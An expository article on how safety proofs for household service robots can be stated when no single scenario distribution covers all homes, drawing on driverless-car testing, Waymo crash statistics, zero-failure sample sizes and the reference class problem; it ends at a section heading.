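# Safety proofs for service robots in open environments that no single scenario distribution describes

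## What a robot safety proof states

A service robot does useful work for people outside a factory, such as cleaning a floor, fetching a glass or helping an older person out of a chair. A safety proof for such a robot is a mathematical or statistical argument that it will do no harm, or will do harm only rarely, under stated conditions. The proof should cover cases that nobody has tested as well as those that somebody has.

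Conditions in a factory are fairly easy to specify, because a fence keeps people out and the same part arrives at the same spot all day. A home is an open environment, meaning one whose objects, people and tasks the robot's maker cannot list or control in advance. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, describe a single machine that cooks and folds laundry, and that might also repair a car or look after a sick relative. Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues (2026), in *Failing Gracefully*, consider household robots that share their space with people and pets, and regard some failures, such as software crashes and worn hardware, as inevitable. If some failures will happen anyway, the useful thing to prove is how often they happen. That depends on how often each situation comes up, and nobody has one count of situations that holds for every home.

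### A hot drink, a person and a dog

*Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a household robot that carries a hot drink past a person or a dog and must not spill it on either. This is a modest task in a tidy laboratory. In a home, a chair may have moved into the planned path, a new request may arrive while the robot still holds the cup, or the floor may give less grip than the controller assumes. Somebody may also order the robot to hurry, or the robot may fail to detect the person.

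Stopping does not always help either. In an experiment reported by Tsai and colleagues, a robot arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds under a controller that ignored the liquid, and the water tilted by 22.3 degrees and spilled. When the controller accounted for the liquid's motion, the arm took 0.87 seconds to stop and the water tilted by 5.3 degrees. The safety of an emergency stop therefore depends on what the robot is carrying, so a description of the situation has to include the load.

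A scenario, written s, is one complete run of events that the robot may face, including the place, the objects, the people, the request and the starting state. In one scenario, for example, the robot might carry a full mug of tea down a narrow hallway with a loose rug while an elderly woman walks toward it and a sleeping dog wakes up. Changing one detail, such as filling the mug only halfway, makes it a different scenario.

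The failure function f(s) records how the run ends. In its simplest version, f(s) is 1 if the robot fails and 0 if it does not. For the drink, failure could mean that hot liquid reaches the person or the dog. A robot that gives up and sets the cup down safely on a table then scores 0, even though it did not deliver the drink. The function is specific to the robot and its software, so a software update changes f even when nothing in the home has changed.

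Someone has to define f, and a proof covers only the harms that f includes. Sinha and colleagues describe the traditional notion of physical safety as keeping the robot and its surroundings out of a set of unsafe physical states. That works for collisions and spills, but much less well for what they call semantic safety, the common-sense rules about what objects are for and who is receiving them. One of their examples is a robot that hands an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old. They consider it infeasible to list all such rules. In the running example, a robot that hands a toddler a scalding mug without spilling any would score 0 under the definition above.

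Scores can also take values other than 0 and 1. Nguyen and colleagues combine the probability of a harmful interaction during a failure with the severity of its outcome, so a splash on a paw and a scald on a face would get different scores. The rest of this section uses the cruder 0-or-1 scores because their average is a failure rate.

Taking that average requires the scenario distribution, P, which describes how likely each scenario is where the robot works. The average of f over P is the residual risk, E_P[f(s)], the expected failure rate that remains once the designers have done what they can. The residual risk must be below the risk threshold, θ.

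### Two forms of proof

He, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, set out two forms that a proof can take. A deterministic proof shows that no scenario in a stated set E leads to failure:

for every s in E, f(s) = 0.

A probabilistic proof shows that the residual risk is below the threshold:

E_P[f(s)] < θ.

A deterministic claim about the hot drink could be that the robot never spills on anyone as long as the mug is at most three-quarters full, the floor has at least a certain grip, and no person or dog moves faster than two metres per second. The claim contains no probabilities and does not depend on how common such deliveries are. A single spill under these conditions would refute it. The proof gives no assurance about a delivery in which a dog bolts down the hallway at four metres per second, because the claim only covers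 speeds up to two metres per second.

A probabilistic claim about the same robot could be that fewer than one in a thousand of the deliveries these robots will make in these homes will end with hot liquid on a person or a dog. This claim covers the bolting dog, weighted by how often dogs bolt. One observed spill no longer refutes the claim, because a few spills are consistent with it. The evidence is usually a sample of deliveries, so the claim normally comes with a stated confidence, such as 95 percent.

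Deterministic proofs have a long record in robotics. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019) surveys the mathematical methods behind them. Its cases include the Care-O-bot, a home assistant in a single known place, the Robot House. The prospects look worse for machines that must cope with many places. He and colleagues know of no proof that a self-driving car will never crash in real traffic, and they expect household robots to run into the same difficulty, so they prefer the probabilistic form.

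Anyone who makes a probabilistic claim must be able to specify which scenarios it averages over. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) illustrates this with an image classifier that recognises cats correctly 95 percent of the time and dogs 85 percent of the time. One tester uses 900 cat pictures and 100 dog pictures and measures an accuracy of 94 percent. Another uses 100 cat pictures and 900 dog pictures and measures 86 percent. At the actual ratio in Germany, roughly four cats to three dogs, the accuracy is 90.7 percent. Both testers counted correctly, but the classifier has no overall accuracy until someone specifies the mix of pictures.

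A robot's failure rate depends on how often it meets each condition, so it can change even when the robot does not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot spills on someone in 1 of 10,000 deliveries without a dog present and in 1 of 200 with one. If dogs are present at 10 percent of deliveries, the residual risk is about 0.6 in 1,000, and the robot meets a threshold of 1 in 1,000. If dogs are present at 30 percent, the risk is about 1.6 in 1,000, and the same robot fails. The break-even point is near 18 percent.

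Someone also has to choose the threshold θ and its unit. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) examines the European Union's AI Act, the risk management framework of the US standards institute NIST and the Council of Europe's convention on AI. All three require high-risk systems to demonstrate safety before deployment, but none gives a number for acceptable risk. A robot that carries four hot drinks a day makes 1,460 deliveries a year. If θ is one in a thousand deliveries, the robot could spill a drink on a person or a dog more than once a year without contradicting the proof.

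He et al. cite a much stricter figure for self-driving cars, from a survey in which half of the respondents would accept a crash rate of 5 in 10 million. The survey's unit is not a delivery, but applying the same rate to deliveries gives a sense of scale. At 5 failures in 10 million deliveries, one household could expect a spill about once in 1,400 years, but a million households with the same robot would still see around 730 spills a year in total.

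### How many clean trials a threshold requires

Suppose that P exists, that a tester can sample test deliveries from it independently, and that none of those deliveries fails. How low a failure rate does this support?

Let p be the true failure rate, which the tester does not know. A single trial passes with probability 1 − p, so n independent trials all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. If p were large, a long run without failure would be a remarkable piece of luck. The usual convention is to rule out any value of p for which that luck would have a probability below 5 percent. The borderline value satisfies

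(1 − p)^n = 0.05, and therefore p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is approximately 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the exact formula for small medical trials, where often none of the few patients has side effects. They warn against concluding from this that the treatment is harmless.

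The table applies the exact formula to the hot drink. The last column assumes one robot running continuously and five minutes per delivery, including the time to refill the cup and put everything back.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials without failure, at 95% confidence | Time for one robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 2.4 hours |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 25 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 250 hours |
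| 5 in 10 million | about 6 million | 57 years |

A laboratory with enough time could therefore test for a threshold of one in a thousand. Testing for the stricter one would take a hundred robots about seven months, with real hot drinks and dogs, and after every software update the testers would have to decide whether to start again. Sinha and colleagues point out that real-world safety testing is "unsafe by definition", as well as slow and expensive.

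The 95 percent is a confidence level, separate from the threshold. *CORE-RL* (2026), which describes a way to certify controllers trained by trial and error, uses the confidence level to account for luck in the sample and the threshold to express how much risk the people deploying the system will tolerate. If a buyer wants 99 percent confidence in the same one-in-a-thousand rate, the 3 in the rule becomes 4.6 and the tester needs about 4,600 clean trials. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, uses two-sided intervals, which give an upper bound of 6.0 percent after 60 clean trials. The one-sided rule used here gives 4.9 percent for the same trials.

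A robot that only just meets the threshold will probably fail the test. If its true spill rate is half the threshold of one in a thousand, it has only a 22 percent chance of completing 2,995 deliveries without a spill. At a tenth of the threshold, the chance rises to 74 percent. The tester can allow for some bad luck by deciding beforehand to accept one failure, but the test then needs about 4,740 trials. Deciding this after the first spill is not valid, because the tester would be changing the rule to fit the result.

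All of these figures assume independent trials and a single unchanging P. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, cautions that robot trials may be correlated because they share a setup or an operator, or because the robot runs continuously. It adds that bounds of this kind do not establish that a robot can cope with a shift in the distribution. For example, a tester who makes 3,000 deliveries in one flat with a placid old dog learns a good deal about how the robot performs there, but almost nothing about how it would perform around the neighbour's puppy.

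However, the rule does not require a formula for P. The tester does not have to know how often dogs bolt or how many hallways have loose rugs, as long as the test deliveries come from the same distribution as the real ones.

### What "universal distribution" means

Each home h has a scenario distribution P_h. Here, a universal distribution for a type of robot is a single distribution P* such that P_h = P* for every home h where robots of that type work. If one existed, a tester could sample deliveries in any of these homes and the result would hold in all the others. He and colleagues raise the possibility that "no universal distribution exists" for some systems.

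Taken literally, the condition fails for any two homes where only one has a dog, because the probability that a dog crosses the robot's path is positive in that home and practically zero in the other.

A proof can also use an average over homes. Anyone with a definite list of homes and each home's share of all deliveries can combine the separate distributions into one mixture. This mixture describes the whole fleet but may not describe any single home. If the residual risk under the mixture is below θ and every home makes equally many deliveries, then fewer than one home in ten can have a failure rate of 10θ or more, because a tenth of homes failing at that rate would alone bring the average up to θ. The proof does not identify these homes, so a family learns little from it about the risk in its own kitchen, though it may be all that an insurer covering the whole fleet needs.

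The universal distribution is unrelated to the universal prior of algorithmic information theory, despite the similar name. That prior, which goes back to the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, assigns a probability to every possible sequence of symbols and gives higher probabilities to those that short computer programs can produce. It gives an idealised learner a starting point for prediction. Its definition uses no data from homes, so it contains no information about how often people leave rugs in hallways.

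### Three ways in which P can be missing

A proof may still be possible with a less general P, even without a universal distribution. This depends on why P is missing, and people who say "the distribution is unknown" may mean any of three things.

P may be fixed but unknown. For example, in a block of 200 serviced flats with identical floor plans, long-standing tenants and a settled routine of morning coffee and evening tea, a dog stands in the way at some fixed fraction of deliveries, even though nobody has measured it. Statisticians built the zero-failure rule for this situation. If the tester picks flats and times at random and independently, 2,995 deliveries without a failure support the claim, at 95 percent confidence, that fewer than one in a thousand deliveries in this building fail. The random choice justifies applying the claim to the whole building. A tester who visits only tenants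 who volunteer is sampling from a different distribution.

P may also change over time or because of the robot. A baby learns to crawl, or a Christmas tree narrows the hallway for three weeks. A dog that has licked up spilled milk learns to follow the robot, which makes the dangerous scenarios more frequent. People step closer to the robot once they are used to it. Tsai and colleagues stress that the physical world has no reset, so finishing, cancelling or switching a task does not undo what the robot did before. Tea that the robot dripped in the morning is part of the starting state of the afternoon's delivery, so successive deliveries in one home are not independent draws.

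In such a home, the tester can still make a safety claim limited to a specific period. For example, the tester can report that this software version had a failure rate below one in a thousand in these homes between March and May, and can list the changes that would make the claim no longer apply. *R-BED* argues that evidence about any AI system supports a claim only for the configuration, conditions and period in which the evidence was produced. Extending the claim to next winter requires a further assumption about how much the homes will have changed by then.

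Another option is to make each scenario longer. If one scenario is a month in a home, the dripped tea and what the dog learns all fall within it, and months in different homes may be close to independent. The 2,995 clean trials then become a month of use in each of 2,995 homes, and they support a claim about the share of homes that have a spill in their first month. This claim is useful, but it doesn't cover the second year, and supporting it takes far more robots.

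In the remaining case P is undefined, because no one has fixed the population of places. A maker may announce a robot "for household use" without specifying whether that includes a farmhouse with six dogs, a student flat with bicycles stored in the hallway, or homes in countries where the robot is not yet on sale. Which homes should count is open to argument. Until someone decides, there is no true proportion of deliveries with a dog in the way, so collecting more data will not help. The sentence "this robot fails in fewer than one in a thousand household deliveries" is then neither true nor false, just as the classifier had no accuracy before someone chose the mix of pictures.

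The maker can solve this by choosing a population, for example the 5,000 homes with a signed contract on 1 March. P is then fixed but unknown, and the maker can begin sampling. A maker who will not or cannot name a population can still make claims that hold for any mix of homes, such as a deterministic proof over a stated set of scenarios or a bound on the risk in the worst kind of home. With the invented rates from before, 1 in 10,000 without a dog and 1 in 200 with one, the residual risk is at most 1 in 200 for every mix of the two. The maker needs no P across homes for this bound, but does need a reliable rate for each kind of home, and the bound is five times too high to meet a threshold of 1 in 1,000.

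## Why roads yield a scenario distribution more readily than homes

Makers of driverless cars also need a scenario distribution before they can claim an average failure rate, and they are much closer to having one than makers of household robots. Engineers can list most of what matters in a highway collision, and they have recordings of millions of miles of ordinary traffic. They can compare crashes per mile with those of human drivers, and operators can keep their cars off roads that cause trouble. Homes offer very few of these advantages, all of which have limits even on roads, as events on American freeways showed in 2026.

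### From recorded traffic to a scenario model

To estimate how often scenarios occur, one must first choose the variables that describe them. On a highway, a few variables capture much of what matters, because a collision depends mostly on the speeds of the vehicles, their lanes and the gaps between them. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, built a model of highway traffic from these quantities.

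The recordings came from two University of Michigan programmes. In one, 2,842 equipped vehicles drove 34.9 million miles in Ann Arbor. In the other, 108 randomly chosen drivers used sixteen instrumented Honda Accords for more than 40 days. The researchers kept only highway driving at 20 to 40 metres per second, in daylight and on dry roads, which left about 186 million data points and 14,000 lane changes.

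They sorted the recorded driving into six situations, such as driving freely, following another car and cutting in, and a driver's possible next actions into 33 manoeuvres: a left lane change, a right lane change and 31 levels of acceleration or braking. Then they counted how often drivers chose each manoeuvre at given speeds and distances. For example, if drivers 30 metres behind a car at the same speed braked gently in 2 percent of the recorded moments, a simulated driver in that position does the same with a probability of 2 percent. Starting from recorded speeds and gaps, the simulator draws one manoeuvre for every vehicle, moves the traffic forward by one second and repeats.

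The simulator provides an estimate of P, written P-hat. He and colleagues also suggest estimating P from observed data, because real environments are usually too complex for a theoretical distribution. After about 20,000 kilometres of simulated driving, the speeds and gaps in the Michigan model closely matched the recorded ones. This is good evidence that the model is accurate for ordinary traffic in the recorded conditions. It is weaker evidence for rare manoeuvres, which hardly affect the overall distribution of speeds and gaps, and no evidence for rain, night driving or another country.

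No short list of variables covers a household robot's scenarios as well as one covers driving scenarios. Tsai and colleagues describe a robot that moves a desk lamp whose cord has caught on the handle of a glass pitcher near the edge of the table. The arm never touches the pitcher but could drag it to the floor. A list of objects, positions and speeds would not include the loop in the cord. The maker can add a variable for tangled cords after thinking of them, but the next home may have a hazard that the list still omits, such as a tablecloth with one corner shut in a drawer.

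Recordings are also harder to get in homes. A car can film other road users on a public street, but a company developing a home robot would have to film people in their kitchens and bedrooms. Those recordings would be less useful too, because if they were made before the first robots arrived, they wouldn't show how toddlers and dogs behave around a robot carrying tea. A driverless car takes the place of a human-driven one, so recordings of human traffic already show roughly how others behave around a vehicle in that position.

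### Making rare crashes common

Even with a good traffic model, crashes are so rare that a tester who simply lets it run will wait a long time for one. Feng, Sun and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), simulated a driverless car over stretches of 400 metres and measured a crash rate of 1.58 in 10 million. To estimate a small probability p to within 30 percent, with 90 percent confidence, a tester needs about

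n = (1.645 / 0.3)² / p ≈ 30 / p

tests, which is enough to see around 30 crashes. Here that comes to 190 million tests, or 76 million kilometres, for a single version of the software.

The usual solution is to make dangerous scenarios more frequent in the test and to correct for this afterwards, which statisticians call importance sampling. The tester draws scenarios from a more dangerous distribution Q and multiplies each failure by the weight P(s)/Q(s). The average stays the same, because

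E_P[f(s)] = Σ P(s) · f(s) = Σ Q(s) · [P(s)/Q(s)] · f(s).

In an invented example, another car cuts in sharply on 1 in 10,000 stretches of road, and the tested car crashes in 1 percent of those cases. The true crash rate from cut-ins is therefore 1 in a million stretches. A tester who stages a sharp cut-in on every second stretch sees about 50 crashes in 10,000 tests. Each crash is weighted by the real cut-in rate divided by the staged rate, 0.0001/0.5, so it counts as 0.0002 of a crash. The weighted total is 0.01 crashes in 10,000 tests, which is again 1 in a million.

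The difficulty is choosing which vehicles should drive dangerously, and when. Feng and colleagues (2021) multiplied the natural probability of each manoeuvre by the estimated probability that it would lead to a crash with the tested car. When this product was high enough for a nearby vehicle, the simulator drew that vehicle's next manoeuvre from a more dangerous distribution, while other traffic drove normally. It changed fewer than 2 percent of the manoeuvres around the tested car. One driving program then needed 87,000 tests instead of 44 million, and another needed 23,000 instead of 141 million.

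For the 2023 paper, Feng and colleagues trained a neural network to make these choices and discarded the uneventful moments from its training data. Crashes then happened in 3.21 of every 1,000 tests. Each crash counted on average as about one twenty-thousandth of a crash, and the number of tests needed fell from 190 million to about 91,000. The group also drove a real Lincoln on two test tracks amid simulated traffic.

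These methods reduce the number of tests needed, but they do not help a tester who has no good estimate of P, because P is in the numerator of every weight. If real drivers cut in three times as often as the model assumes, the estimated rate of cut-in crashes will be a third of the true rate, and further tests will not reveal the error.

He and colleagues would like to see importance sampling extended from cars to other robots. A laboratory could easily stage a thousand deliveries in a mock kitchen with a dog that bolts each time. Suppose the robot spills the drink on somebody in 20 of them. If dogs bolt during 1 in 1,000 real deliveries, these spills add 0.02 in 1,000 to the residual risk. If dogs bolt during 1 in 20, they add 1 in 1,000, which is enough on its own to reach a threshold of 1 in 1,000. The laboratory can measure how often the robot spills a drink on somebody when a dog bolts,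 but estimating how often dogs bolt requires data from homes.

### Crashes per mile and the human baseline

A failure rate needs a unit of exposure, and for roads that unit has long been the mile travelled. Police record crashes and state agencies estimate how far people drive, so a machine's crash rate can be compared with that of human drivers.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, publishes a comparison of its cars' crash rates with those of human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82 percent. For crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, the reduction was 95 percent.

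To calculate the human crash rate, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) matches human driving to Waymo's by vehicle type, road type and location. Waymo also adjusts for injury crashes not reported to the police and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The human benchmark is 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. The overall figure of 3.77 averages the five areas, weighted by Waymo's miles in each. With equal weights it would be 4.17, and Waymo's own rate would be 0.68. Waymo's large advantage therefore doesn't depend on the mix of cities, although the human rate changes noticeably with it.

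An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), supports the general result. It compared about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion human miles in the same places. Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. The difference ranged from 76 percent fewer in Phoenix to 4 percent more in Austin, where the sample was small.

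The match was imperfect, however. Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, notes that half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes. IIHS also could not calculate a crash rate for any other company, because the rules require companies to report crashes but not miles.

This missing-miles problem is worse for household robots. It is not obvious whether to count failures per hour, per task or per object handled. A robot that spills one drink in 1,000 deliveries looks much safer per hour if it spends most of the day folding towels. There is also no human baseline, because although hospitals may count the scalds they treat, nobody counts the cups of tea that people carry through their homes without incident. A maker can have its robots log their deliveries, but that gives only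 the robots' failure rate.

### What happened on the freeways in 2026

An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system's designers intend it to operate. A taxi company can enforce one because it owns the cars, chooses the streets and can call the whole fleet back. If the cars perform badly in some part of the domain, the company can remove that part and keep the rest.

Waymo has had to do this several times. According to a recall report published by NHTSA, the US road safety agency, Waymo's cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it improved the cars' response to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes with active construction. The company paused its freeway rides again and recalled thousands of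 vehicles in June. According to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, it returned to the freeways in July.

On 5 November three of Waymo's driverless cars entered a construction zone, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California barred the company's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in all its markets (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

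A scenario model can easily omit something as familiar as road works, even when they are planned, as the Phoenix closures were. The Michigan model describes how vehicles interact and contains no cones or road workers, so sampling from it could not have produced these events.

The problem would not have shown up in Waymo's crash record either. The 82 percent figure excludes freeways. Waymo says the recent encounters on US 101 caused no injuries or collisions, so a failure function that counts injury crashes would score them 0 even if freeways were included. The state regulator used a different idea of failure when it called the cars' repeated entry into active construction zones an "imminent hazard to public safety".

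Learning from each event may not be enough. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* quotes the regulator's finding that the November incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action for similar ones in May. Phil Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, argues that extra training on a rare situation sometimes fails to solve the problem, and that there are too many rare situations to collect. Together, these situations occur often enough to matter.

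More data helps slowly when there are many kinds of odd event and each is rare. If there are 10,000 kinds, and each happens on 1 in 10 million trips, then some odd event happens on about 1 in 1,000 trips. After a million trips, a company has seen about 1,000 odd events, but more than 9,000 of the kinds have never come up. Those unseen kinds will still occur on about 0.9 in 1,000 trips.

Roads are open environments too, and an estimated distribution for them will have gaps. But an operator that finds a gap can avoid that kind of road, as Waymo did when it left the freeways and kept driving in cities. A maker of household robots can disable drink-carrying with a software update and state in the manual that the robot is not for homes with small children, but it cannot control who visits, including grandchildren. It also cannot keep the robot out of the kitchen at dinner time, when the kitchen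 is most crowded, without removing much of the reason to own one.

### Rules, requests and leftovers

The list of 33 manoeuvres works as well as it does partly because traffic law and lane markings leave drivers few options. The recordings include drivers who break the rules, and a driver who speeds usually still stays in a lane. Koopman points out that good driving also depends on local custom. In Pittsburgh, drivers waiting to turn left sometimes go ahead of the oncoming traffic when the light changes. A hand-held stop sign also means something different from one on a fixed pole, even though a pedestrian may have a hand on either. Even so, the rules narrow the range of behaviour that a model has to cover.

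Hallways have no right of way. Families have unwritten rules for how to behave around a robot, but these differ between homes, and dogs don't follow them. For example, one family teaches its children to stand back when the robot passes, while another lets them ride on it.

Cars and household robots also differ in who sets the task. A taxi passenger chooses the destination, but the maker has decided that the car's job is to drive there. A general household robot takes requests in ordinary language, so the scenario distribution P has to include how often people ask for each thing. This frequency is hard to know before launch because people find out what a robot is good for by trying things. It also changes after an update. For example, a robot that learns to use the oven will get requests involving hot trays, even though the kitchen hasn't changed.

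A car's earlier actions also usually have little effect on what it meets later. A lane change ten minutes ago has little influence on the pedestrians at the next crossing, so it is often reasonable to treat trips as roughly independent. This assumption is less reasonable across a fleet. The three cars that entered the same closure on 5 November count statistically as one event because they ran the same software and met the same cones.

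Successive tasks in one home are not independent, as the dripped tea showed, and the traces of earlier tasks can be hard to see. Tsai and colleagues imagine a robot that wipes up spilled paint with a dark cloth, is interrupted while rinsing the cloth, and later has to wipe a light-coloured chair. A photograph of the folded cloth would not show whether paint remains in it.

### 77,000 trials in four buildings

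The obvious remedy for missing data is to run many robots in real buildings for a long time. *AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi et al., 2024) describes a Google DeepMind project that did this. Over seven months, 53 wheeled robots with arms recorded about 77,000 attempts at handling objects in offices, kitchens and cafeterias. A vision model described what was in front of each robot, and a language model proposed tasks and discarded unsuitable ones. The data include more than 6,650 different instructions, with about a dozen attempts per instruction on average.

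All of this took place in four office buildings. If trials in one building resemble one another, 77,000 of them contain far less information about buildings in general than the number suggests. Survey statisticians have a standard formula for this. With N trials spread evenly over k places, m = N/k trials in each, and a correlation ρ between trials in the same place, the effective number of independent trials is

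N_eff = N / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ).

With four buildings, the 77,000 trials are worth about 400 independent trials if the correlation is only 0.01, and about 40 if it is 0.1. Running ten times as many trials in the same four buildings would hardly change either number, because N_eff can never exceed k/ρ. Spread across 1,000 homes, at 77 per home, the same 77,000 trials would be worth nearly 44,000 independent trials with a correlation of 0.01. These correlations are assumed, and a tester would have to measure them for each kind of failure.

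The trials also do not show how often each scenario occurs in homes. The language model chose the tasks, and its instructions discouraged tasks involving people, animals, sharp or fragile objects, or electrical equipment. That was sensible for collecting data, but it removed most of the scenarios that a safety proof for a household robot would need to cover.

Ahn and colleagues measured success at tasks, which is different from avoiding harm. A simple scripted program succeeded in 21 percent of its attempts, people controlling the robots remotely in 82 percent, and RT-2, a learned model that had done well elsewhere, in 4.7 percent. The researchers attributed RT-2's low rate to rooms and objects that differed greatly from its training data, and to the need to move around. These results are from 2024 robots, and later models do much better at ordinary tasks. But they show that a success rate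 measured in one set of places may be a poor guide to success in another.

Tests in unfamiliar homes are more relevant, but they usually involve few homes. The 2025 paper *π0.5*, from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, describes a model trained partly on data from mobile robots in about a hundred homes. The researchers tested it in three real homes outside its training data, with jobs such as putting dishes in a sink and laundry in a basket. The robot could do useful work in kitchens and bedrooms it had never seen. This was an important result for capability, but three homes are a very small sample for a safety claim about homes in general. Even if a tester picks three homes at random and sees no serious failure in any of them, the zero-failure rule only excludes the possibility that more than 63 percent of homes would have one.

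### Which homes to average over

Even if someone solved the data problem and measured the spill rate in every home in the country, it would still be unclear which rate to assign to the robot. The robot might spill hot liquid on someone in 1 of 20,000 deliveries in a flat with one adult, but in 1 of 400 in a house with a toddler and a dog. Like the picture classifier's accuracy, its overall rate depends on the mix of homes, and nothing about its motors or software determines which mix to use.

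Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In the nineteenth century the logician John Venn observed that any individual belongs to indefinitely many classes, and the frequency of an event can differ from class to class. One house can belong to the classes of houses with toddlers, houses with dogs, houses on hills and houses whose owners like very hot tea.

Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century philosopher of science, recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. For the robot, this would mean narrowing from houses with a toddler to houses with a toddler and a dog, and so on until the data become too thin. This is practical but does not always give a single answer. There may be good statistics for houses with toddlers and for houses with narrow hallways, but none for houses with both. If the two rates differ, a family with a toddler and a narrow hallway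 still does not know which to use.

Alan Hájek, in *The Reference Class Problem is Your Problem Too* (2007), argues that this problem arises in some form under all the main interpretations of probability, not just the one that defines probability as a frequency. A statistician who treats probability as a degree of belief still has to decide which features of the house should affect that belief. Hájek proposes treating conditional probability as basic. On this view, a spill has a probability only given a house of a certain kind.

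This proposal suits robots well. The maker would publish 1 in 20,000 for a flat with one adult and 1 in 400 for a house with a toddler and a dog, and both could be true. But as Hájek acknowledges, someone making a decision still needs to know which conditional probability to act on. Parents can look up the figure for houses like theirs, if the maker has measured it. A regulator who must approve or reject the robot for everyone needs a way to combine the figures, which the measurements do not provide.

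Road safety has the same problem, since Waymo's cars could look better or worse depending on whether they are compared with all drivers in California, drivers at night or only sober drivers. Waymo and its critics can still argue usefully because they mostly agree to compare the cars with human drivers who cover the same distance on the same kinds of street in the same cities. Nobody has reached a similar agreement for household tasks such as serving tea.

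### Letting sales define the population

A maker can reply that the homes that count are those with a signed contract, and that the robots' logs record how many deliveries each home contributes. This works for a fixed group of customers, and particularly well if the maker rents out its robots and keeps a register of where they are, which makes its position similar to Waymo's.

The average spill rate can rise above the safety threshold when growth changes the mix of homes. Suppose the first 5,000 customers are mostly single professionals, and only 10 percent of their homes have a toddler and a dog. With the rates from before, and treating all the other homes like the one-adult flat, the average is about 0.3 spills in 1,000 deliveries, well below a threshold of 1 in 1,000. In the second year, the company lowers the price and advertises to parents. Another 20,000 households buy the robot, and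 half of them have a toddler and a dog. Such households now make up 42 percent of all 25,000 homes, which raises the average to about 1.08 in 1,000, above the threshold.

The first proof was correct for the first 5,000 homes and would be misleading only if the company kept using it for the other 20,000. The example also shows that a maker has some control over its own failure rate, since it can look safe by selling first to careful people without pets. A regulator may reasonably want to choose the population itself or require separate figures for different kinds of household.

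Even a fixed list becomes outdated as customers have babies, adopt dogs, move house or sell the robot. A taxi company can check where its cars drove last month and reweight its figures to match. To do the same, a robot maker would need to know about changes inside each home, such as a toddler moving in, and some families may not want their robot to report them.

### A vacuum, a hospital robot and a home manipulator

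Some service robots are more like cars than others. The table compares a robot vacuum, a robot that delivers supplies inside a hospital, and a home manipulator (a general household robot with arms). The entries are rough judgements about typical machines.

| Condition | Robot vacuum | Hospital delivery robot | Home manipulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed list of variables | Mostly: floors, furniture, stairs, cables | Mostly: corridors, doors, lifts, people | No |
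| Domain someone can restrict | Partly, by the owner | Yes, by the hospital | Hardly |
| Unit of exposure and human baseline | Hours of cleaning, no baseline | Trips, with staff pushing trolleys as a possible baseline | Neither |
| Recorded data | Available from robots in use | Available at each site | Little |
| Shared rules for others | No | Some, for trained staff | No |
| Task fixed by the maker | Yes | Yes | No |
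| Independence from earlier actions | Usually | Usually | No |

The vacuum operates in the same homes as the manipulator, and no universal distribution exists for it either. The lack of one matters much less for the vacuum, because f is 0 in almost every scenario. A light, slow machine that stays on the floor cannot scald anyone, whatever mix of toddlers and dogs lives in the home, so a bound for the worst kind of home may be enough. Stairs and loose cables still deserve attention, as do dog feces, which the robot may spread through the house.

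A hospital delivery robot is heavier and can hurt a patient, but the hospital can decide which corridors it uses and when, and can train the staff. In *Testing Service Robots in the Field*, Ortega, Hochgeschwender and Berger studied a comparable machine, a disinfection robot with a fixed task and pre-specified routes. Its ultraviolet lamps can injure people, so it switches them off when its cameras detect someone nearby. The developers tested it for ten months in real buildings. They grouped similar cases to keep the number of tests manageable, and they also deliberately tried to make the robot fail. Ortega and colleagues found that trying to make it fail helped uncover cases that the written risk assessment could have missed. Even a fixed task on a fixed route produced surprises, but the engineers had a definite place to look for them. For a robot like this, a separate scenario distribution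 for each hospital is a realistic goal.

The home manipulator meets none of the conditions well, and it can do the most harm because it handles hot, sharp and heavy things close to people. Its maker can come closer to meeting them by giving up some generality. A robot that only carries lidded cups, in serviced flats the maker has inspected, has a fixed task, a definite list of places and a natural unit of exposure. It would be much more like the hospital robot than like a machine that cooks, folds laundry and looks after a sick relative.

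## How a wrong distribution weakens the proof

A maker who cannot observe P has to base the proof on an estimate, P-hat, which will be wrong somewhere. He et al. derive a four-term bound on the residual risk. One term is the error in the estimated distribution, and running more tests drawn from P-hat does not reduce it.

### Proving part of the space safe

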